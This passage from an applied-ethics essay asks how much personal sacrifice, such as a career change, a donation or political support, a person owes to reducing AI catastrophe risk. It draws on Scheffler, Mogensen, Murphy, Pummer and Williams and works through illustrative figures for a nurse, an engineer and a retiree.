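| Restrictive rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Supervaluational rule | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Forbidden |

All three rules forbid doing nothing, because saving the stranger is better whichever probability one uses. The cost to the agent might still excuse her, but her uncertainty about AI does not. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, people could choose either option as calmly as they choose between two identical cans of soup, but most don't feel that way. The restrictive rule is hard to accept here because it forbids saving a dying man at no risk to anyone.

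The result changes if we include the distant future. Suppose there are specific reasons to think that saving lives locally will eventually cost as many as 1,000 lives, and others to think it will save as many as 1,000. Counting the stranger's own life, the outcome of saving him ranges from 999 lives lost to 1,001 saved. Saving him is no longer better than doing nothing on every probability, so the liberal rule permits all three options. Cluelessness about the distant future can therefore excuse inaction, but it excuses AI safety work just as easily and gives no reason to prefer the hospital.

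Treating this uncertainty as a reason not to act would also excuse far too much. As Greaves points out, people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and governments face it when they raise taxes. Few people conclude that it makes no difference what they do. Most consider the arguments as well as they can and accept that the final judgement is partly arbitrary.

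Local aid has an advantage for someone who counts only people now alive. Saving the stranger might affect those people's risk from AI, but it is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it. She can set aside this simple cluelessness, whereas the AI project may still do serious harm for reasons she can name. If she is a non-consequentialist, she can also consider things other than outcomes. When she cannot tell whether the project will help or harm, she may reasonably decide on the basis of the stranger's claim to be rescued, a promise to a colleague, or her ties to the people she would help.

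That is a reason to choose the stranger over this particular project, but other AI safety work may have fewer ways to backfire. For example, helping a company protect its models from theft does much less to attract customers to them than a better training method would.

Greaves notes that some donors respond to cluelessness by giving less. This is understandable if they are worried about wasting their money, but it is a poor way to avoid doing harm. Giving half as much to a project that may backfire roughly halves both the possible harm and the possible benefit, and the donor is no more likely to be right about which will happen. The donor would do better to spend some of the money on finding out whether the project is likely to help or harm.

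## How much sacrifice, and whether to change careers

Suppose someone has found AI safety work that is unlikely to backfire and lowers the risk by one in a billion. She still has to decide how much to sacrifice for it. The running case leaves this question out because both options require the same sacrifice from her. A new career in AI safety might last decades and require her to give up money, friendships and a job she loves.

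The demandingness objection is that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much of people. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel discusses Tim Mulgan's example of a person called Affluent, who has already given a lot to charity and now buys expensive theatre tickets. Consequentialists must condemn the purchase if the money could have relieved serious need, and that seems unreasonable. But as *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) points out, anyone who gives beneficence a substantial place in morality has the same problem. Non-consequentialists also need to say where the duty stops.

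### How many times more one may count oneself

Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed a prerogative that lets each person give her own interests a certain number of times more weight than other people's. If *B* is the benefit to others, *C* is her own sacrifice and *M* is the number of times more she may count herself, she must help only when

*B* > *M* × *C*.

We can measure both sides in lives. Suppose a career change would be as bad for her as losing a tenth of the life she has left, so that *C* = 0.1, and would save eight lives in expectation. She must make the change if *M* is below 8/0.1 = 80, and may refuse if it is above 80. If the change would save 8,000 lives, she must make it unless *M* is above 80,000. (Scheffler's own wording compares her sacrifice with the net gain, which makes the first figure 79.)

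Scheffler doesn't say how large *M* is. He thinks the question is unavoidable for almost anyone who is neither an egoist nor a consequentialist. One way to look for a plausible value is to think about physical danger. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, points out that on such a view nobody has to take a risk of death of *n*/*M* to save *n* people for certain. This gives the following limits:

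| *M* | Risk of death she may refuse to take to save one stranger | Expected lives above which she must accept the career change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 in 80 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 80,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 8,000 |

Few people would say that a passer-by must accept a one-in-ten chance of dying to save a stranger, and one in 80 also seems a lot to ask. But it would be shameful to let a stranger die to avoid a risk of one in 80,000, which is what an average American faces over about 125 car trips. So *M* is probably somewhere between 80 and 80,000. If so, she may refuse a career change that saves eight lives, but not one that saves 8,000. But plausible estimates of how many lives one more recruit to AI safety would save range from less than one to 8,000.

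Gifts of money show a weakness in the formula. Suppose a well-off American values her own life at $10 million, roughly as American agencies do. Giving $5,500 for malaria nets then costs her the equivalent of 0.00055 of a life and saves one life. If *M* is 1,000, she must keep giving until the next gift would cost her at least a thousandth of a life. If the harm of losing a dollar is inversely proportional to the money she has left, she may stop only after giving away about 45 percent of her money. If *M* is 2,000, she need not give anything. Most people think she should give something but not nearly half, and only a narrow range of values for *M* implies this. Mogensen notes that several philosophers, including Liam Murphy and Richard Arneson, have doubted whether any reasonable *M* could limit the demands of beneficence.

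One could drop the fixed multiplier. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) defends a prerogative on which sacrifices and benefits need not increase in proportion. For instance, one might have to give up a hundredth of one's life to save eight people but only a tenth to save 8,000. Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality cannot require them, however high the stakes.

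Kagan (1982), in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, found Scheffler's defence of the prerogative inadequate. As Sobel explains, Kagan objected that the prerogative would let people cause harm for their own benefit as readily as it lets them allow harm. If *M* is 80, a man could poison his uncle for an inheritance worth more to him than an eightieth of a life. Most non-consequentialists can avoid this by adding a side-constraint against harming. An engineer whose well-paid job makes an AI catastrophe more likely therefore can't justify keeping it merely by appealing to what he would lose by leaving.

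### Demands from the far future

Philosophers mostly developed these arguments with famine and poverty in mind. Mogensen argues that several of them fail, or even reverse, when the demands are for the sake of the far future.

He first considers how large the prerogative would have to be. On Bostrom's calculation, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Someone who refuses to die for so small a reduction must then count her own life more than 100 million times as much as a stranger's. On more generous estimates of the future population, that multiple would have to exceed 10²⁰. With a multiple that large, she could refuse a one-in-12-billion risk of death even if accepting it were certain to save all 8 billion people now alive, which is absurd.

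If we count only people now alive, the same reduction saves 80 lives, and an *M* above 80, which is not absurd, lets her refuse to die for it. So someone who accepts the argument about high stakes only for people who already exist can keep a prerogative of ordinary size.

Mogensen next asks whether it is just bad luck that morality demands so much. Elizabeth Ashford and Peter Railton have defended consequentialist views by blaming their demands on the state of the world. Ashford says we live in a constant emergency, because there are always people in desperate need whom the well-off could help. She thinks impartial beneficence would leave people free to pursue their own projects in a fairer world.

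Mogensen replies with a simple model that economists use to work out how much each generation should save for later ones. Every generation is the same size, and nobody is poorer than anybody else alive at the time. If *r* is the return on savings, *δ* is the chance of extinction in each period and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, the best share of output to save is about

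(*r* − *δ*)/(*η* × *r*).

With *r* = 4 percent, *δ* = 0.1 percent and *η* = 1, people should save 97.5 percent of everything they produce. The demand is extreme only because savings keep growing and there are so many future people to benefit; nobody in this scenario faces an emergency. Setting *η* at 2 halves the share people should save, but it also increases what the rich owe the poor today. Someone who spends $36,000 a year might have to give up nearly half of it to prevent a 1 percent fall in the spending of someone who lives on $360.

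The model is a good reply to Ashford about distant generations. But for people now alive, AI risk looks much more like the emergencies she has in mind. If companies built AI systems slowly and governments supervised them well, an ordinary person could probably do very little to make an AI catastrophe less likely, and would have little reason to rearrange their life.

Mogensen also considers the burdens on people nobody helps. In one of Sobel's examples, Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die without one of them. Many people think a morality that required Joe to give her a kidney would be too demanding. Sally could reply that a morality that lets him keep both is even more demanding for her. Sobel concludes that the demandingness objection already assumes that the sacrifices morality requires matter more than the losses it allows. Non-consequentialists can accept this if they have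 a reason other than demandingness to treat the two differently.

Because of the non-identity problem, most people in the distant future could not give Sally's answer. But poor people alive today will suffer if everyone who could help them works for the future instead. Mogensen therefore thinks that counting these burdens makes utilitarianism look more demanding.

An AI catastrophe, however, would kill people now alive, so they can make the same complaint as Sally. But their complaint against any one person who refuses to help is much weaker than hers. Sally will die if Joe refuses, whereas each of the 8 billion people alive faces an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death if a researcher refuses to change careers.

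### Doing one's fair share

Murphy (1993) proposes a different limit in *The demands of beneficence*. He thinks the duty of beneficence should not require more of a person because others do less. She must do as much good as she can, but need not sacrifice more than she would have to if everyone did their part. In a later book, Murphy argues that the usual complaint about extreme demands does little more than affirm the status quo. He thinks the real fault of utilitarianism is that it is unfair to those who comply with it when others don't. He had already argued in his dissertation, *Fair Morality*, that his approach limits our duties better than Scheffler's prerogative does.

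We can apply this to AI using Shulman and Thornley's measures against global catastrophes, which would cost each American less than $120 a year. On Murphy's view, an American doesn't owe much more than $120 a year towards them even if nobody else pays. In Scheffler's formula, by contrast, whether other people have done their share matters only if it changes how much good she can do.

Mogensen shows that Murphy's limit does not reduce what we must do for the far future. If later generations also comply, they will invest what we save and protect the world we leave them. Our efforts will then do far more good than if they wasted the savings or destroyed themselves, so their compliance increases what we are required to do.

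Earlier generations built nuclear weapons and left us institutions that are badly prepared for dangerous technology, so protecting the future demands more of us than it should have. Their failures don't reduce our share under Murphy's limit, however, because it depends on what would happen if everyone complied *from now on*. Murphy argues that a living person who refuses to do her duty remains responsible for it, so it doesn't become someone else's. That reasoning doesn't apply to the dead, who can no longer do their duty. L. Jonathan Cohen, who defended a similar limit, worried that people would contribute less if they knew others would make up the difference, but this can't influence the dead either.

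The reversal mostly disappears if we care only about people now alive, because saving them from a catastrophe is worth nearly as much whatever later generations do. Full compliance would also require AI companies and the governments that regulate them to do their part. If they all took proper care, the remaining work might need only a few thousand well-paid specialists and some tax money. On Murphy's view, hardly anyone would then have to make a painful career change.

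But the view is less attractive when helping requires little sacrifice. Suppose two bystanders find two children drowning in Singer's pond, and one bystander walks away. Murphy's limit seems to let the other rescue one child and leave the second, because she has done her share, and almost nobody believes this. *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) also disputes Murphy's argument about fairness. The idea of a fair share is more convincing as a reason not to give up one's career than as a reason not to make a second easy rescue.

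### Many small rescues

Rescues that each take little time can still use up much of a life if there are enough of them. Suppose each one takes a ten-thousandth of the rescuer's life, about a day and a half for somebody with 40 years left, and saves one person. If *M* is 80, Scheffler's formula requires her to carry out the first rescue, since 1 is far more than 80 × 0.0001 = 0.008. After 1,000 rescues she has lost a tenth of her life and saved 1,000 people, but the formula still requires the next one, however many she has already carried out.

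Pummer discusses this problem in a chapter on frequent rescues. According to the review of *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a person's permission not to help can grow with the sacrifices she has made, or will make, over her whole life. Someone who has spent ten years caring for refugees may therefore decline a costly rescue that someone who has never helped anybody must carry out.

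The next person in danger needs help just as much, whatever the rescuer has already done. Her past sacrifices strengthen her permitting reason to refuse, but they don't weaken the requiring reason to save him. If he is drowning in front of her and she would only get wet, she should still wade in. Past sacrifices are a better excuse for refusing when the next sacrifice is also large.

Counting sacrifices over a lifetime also explains how each small rescue can seem required when doing all of them is not. When we ask whether someone must make a tiny sacrifice to save one person, we usually imagine that she has done nothing else. Even if she must do it then, she might not have to after thousands of other rescues. This doesn't imply that she may refuse every rescue. Someone who refuses today because she will make large sacrifices later may be acting permissibly, but only if she really will make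 them.

Even with Pummer's limit, many of us must provide at least as much help over our lives as we would have done as effective altruists, according to the abstract of *The rules of rescue* (2023). But according to the review, he doesn't explain how strong a permitting reason has to be to justify refusing to help. A donor who has given away a tenth of her income for 20 years has a stronger permitting reason than before, but she can't tell from Pummer's view whether it is strong enough.

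It is also unclear whether small contributions to AI safety belong in this series of rescues. According to the review, Pummer briefly considers an exception under which one may, and perhaps must, save the single person when there is very little chance of saving the larger group. If that exception covers AI safety work, a person could make all the sacrifices required of her over a lifetime by funding malaria nets, and never be required to make any for AI safety.

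### What a career change takes away

A nurse who becomes an AI policy researcher will probably lose income while she retrains. She also loses the use of her years of nursing training, and for a while she may be worse at her work than much younger colleagues. She may have to move away from her parents or her partner to a city where AI organisations are hiring, and give up a project that matters to her, such as a choir she founded.

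Bernard Williams thought that losses like the last one reveal a deep flaw in consequentialism. A person's most important projects and convictions are part of who she is, and he found it absurd to expect her to set them aside whenever other people's interests added up to more than hers. He called this an attack on her integrity, by which he meant the connection between her actions and her convictions.

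Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with small children, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research further. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse. A person who fears advanced AI and gets a job offer from a company that builds it is in a similar position. Even if she would make the company slightly safer, she may not want to spend her working life helping to build something she thinks nobody should build.

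Scheffler takes the worry seriously. He says it arises because people naturally care about their projects independently of how much those projects matter impartially, whereas consequentialists require them to give each project only as much attention as its impartial value justifies. He also explains why free time does not adequately solve the problem. A morality that required people to produce the best results half of the time and let them do whatever they liked for the rest would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist. Likewise, a nurse who had to spend her weeks on work she found meaningless would take little comfort in still being able to sing on Sundays.

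As Sobel points out, we find integrity persuasive as an excuse only when a person's project prevents her from helping others, not when it requires harming them. The excuse is also weaker when more is at stake. If the nurse were the only person who could stop an AI company from making a fatal mistake, she could hardly justify refusing because of the choir.

Some people would lose nothing by moving into AI safety, and Scheffler's formula gives them no excuse not to, since *M* × 0 is zero for any *M*. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) suggests they might still have a complaint. The paper calls the agent's sacrifice a "red herring" and argues that if utilitarianism is too demanding, that is because it holds people responsible for too much. A person could then say that preventing an AI catastrophe was never her job. That is reasonable to say about the whole problem, but much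 less so about one easy contribution that would save thousands of lives in expectation.

### A nurse, an engineer and a retiree

The same argument about AI risk can have very different implications for different people. The figures below are invented but similar to the earlier estimates.

Suppose the nurse is 42 and would give up the equivalent of a fifth of a life by switching. Her work on AI would save eight lives in expectation, but two patients' lives would be lost because the hospital couldn't fully replace her. The net benefit is six lives, so she must switch only if *M* is below 6/0.2 = 30. Most people would accept a higher *M*, so she may stay on her ward.

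A 28-year-old software engineer who works on computer security might only have to accept a lower salary and more anxious colleagues if he changed careers. If that sacrifice is equivalent to a twentieth of a life and the change saves 87 lives, he must change careers when *M* is below 87/0.05 = 1,740. His case for staying is much weaker than the nurse's, but the figure of 87 depends heavily on how easily another candidate could replace him.

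A retiree is unlikely to start a new career, but she might be able to give $10,000. If she too values her life at $10 million, the gift costs her a thousandth of a life. On Kosonen's cautious estimate, it would save 0.8 lives in expectation, so she must give only if *M* is below 800. But the same money would save 1.8 lives through malaria nets. So on these figures, any duty she has to give doesn't favour AI safety.

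### Switching, finding out, giving and speaking up

A duty to help reduce AI risk may require less than a career change, though people who ask whether they have a duty to work on AI often consider only a new career or nothing. To compare the options, suppose a person has 40 years left, or about 230,000 waking hours, and that changing careers would be a sacrifice equivalent to a tenth of a life and would save eight lives. Suppose also that 100 hours of reading and talking to people would have a 5 percent chance of leading her into that career, and that each hour she spent supporting AI laws would raise by one in a billion the chance that a government adopts measures that lower the risk by one in a thousand.

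| | Sacrifice, in lives | Expected lives saved | Must do it if *M* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change careers | 0.1 | 8 | 80 |
| Give $10,000 to AI safety | 0.001 | 0.8 | 800 |
| Spend 100 hours finding out | 0.00043 | 0.4 | 930 |
| Spend an hour supporting AI laws | 0.0000043 | 0.008 | 1,900 |

The last row is the least certain, since nobody can measure what an hour of support achieves. Still, one can plausibly have a duty to learn about AI safety work, or to support laws that make AI safer, without having a duty to change careers. Supporting such laws also fits Murphy's view well, because it helps make everybody contribute and doesn't require anyone to do much more than their fair share.

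A duty to consider a career makes sense even if one would be free to turn the career down, because most people don't know in advance what they would find. Someone might discover that she could save far more than eight lives, and so would no longer be free to refuse, or that she would enjoy the work and want to switch anyway. But if the nurse already knows that she would never leave her ward, 100 hours of research would be wasted. The duty is strongest for people who have relevant skills and haven't yet settled into a career.

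### Should one build a career on AI risk?

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, makes the best-known case for switching careers. Its guide *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* says that most of its readers "should seriously consider dropping what they're doing" to help advanced AI go well. It argues that the problem is urgent and very neglected, and that the field needs many kinds of people besides researchers, including those who can secure computer systems, run organisations, write for the public or win elections.

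The guide doesn't claim that everyone should switch, and it accepts that some people can't make a large change now, would be much better at other work, or don't find the arguments about AI convincing. It also warns that jobs at leading AI companies vary greatly in their effects and that some do harm. Its advice, which is meant for people who already want to do a lot of good, is therefore closer to a duty to consider switching than to a duty to switch. The organisation behind the guide exists to move people into such careers, so it isn't a neutral judge of them.

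80,000 Hours suggests spending 20 to 200 hours learning about AI and talking to people in the field, and then applying for jobs. It expects most people early in their careers to need one to three years to build relevant skills. It also says that AI which outperforms humans at most tasks might arrive within a decade. If it arrives in five years, someone who trains for three will have only two years left to use what she learned. A short timeline therefore makes the case for changing careers stronger for people like the engineer, who already have the skills, and weaker for people like the nurse.

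*Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, a personal essay, argues that such careers distort people's judgement, because someone whose income and reputation depend on a danger has a reason to keep believing in it. The essay cites Patrick McKenzie's remark that if you want a problem solved, you should make it somebody's project, and if you don't, you should make it somebody's job. It also presents what these talented people might have achieved in medicine, engineering or art as a loss.

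The worry about incentives is fair, but it applies equally to oncologists, and nobody thinks cancer would disappear sooner without them. It applies even more to people who earn their living by building AI and so have a reason to believe it is safe. The essay allows that working to deflect an asteroid due in ten years would be amazing, because people would deal with it and move on. A person who thinks AI is more like the asteroid could treat her work that way, by choosing a specific problem and deciding beforehand what would persuade her to stop. Keeping up her old skills would help, since it is easier to admit a danger has passed if she has another job to go to.

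The good those people might have done in other work is a real loss, and the nurse's figures already include it as the two patients she would otherwise have saved. That loss could easily be decisive for somebody about to discover a malaria vaccine, but it matters much less for somebody who would otherwise design advertisements.

People who do switch careers also need to know when they may rest. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the demand to prevent extinction as nearly crippling. People are commonly advised to look after themselves because this makes them more productive in the long run. The post argues that this reason loses its force if the danger is only a few years away, and that it is bleak to value friendship and love for the extra work they make possible. A prerogative offers a better reason. An AI safety researcher may spend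 the evening with her children because they are her children and it is her life, even if another hour of work would have done slightly more good.
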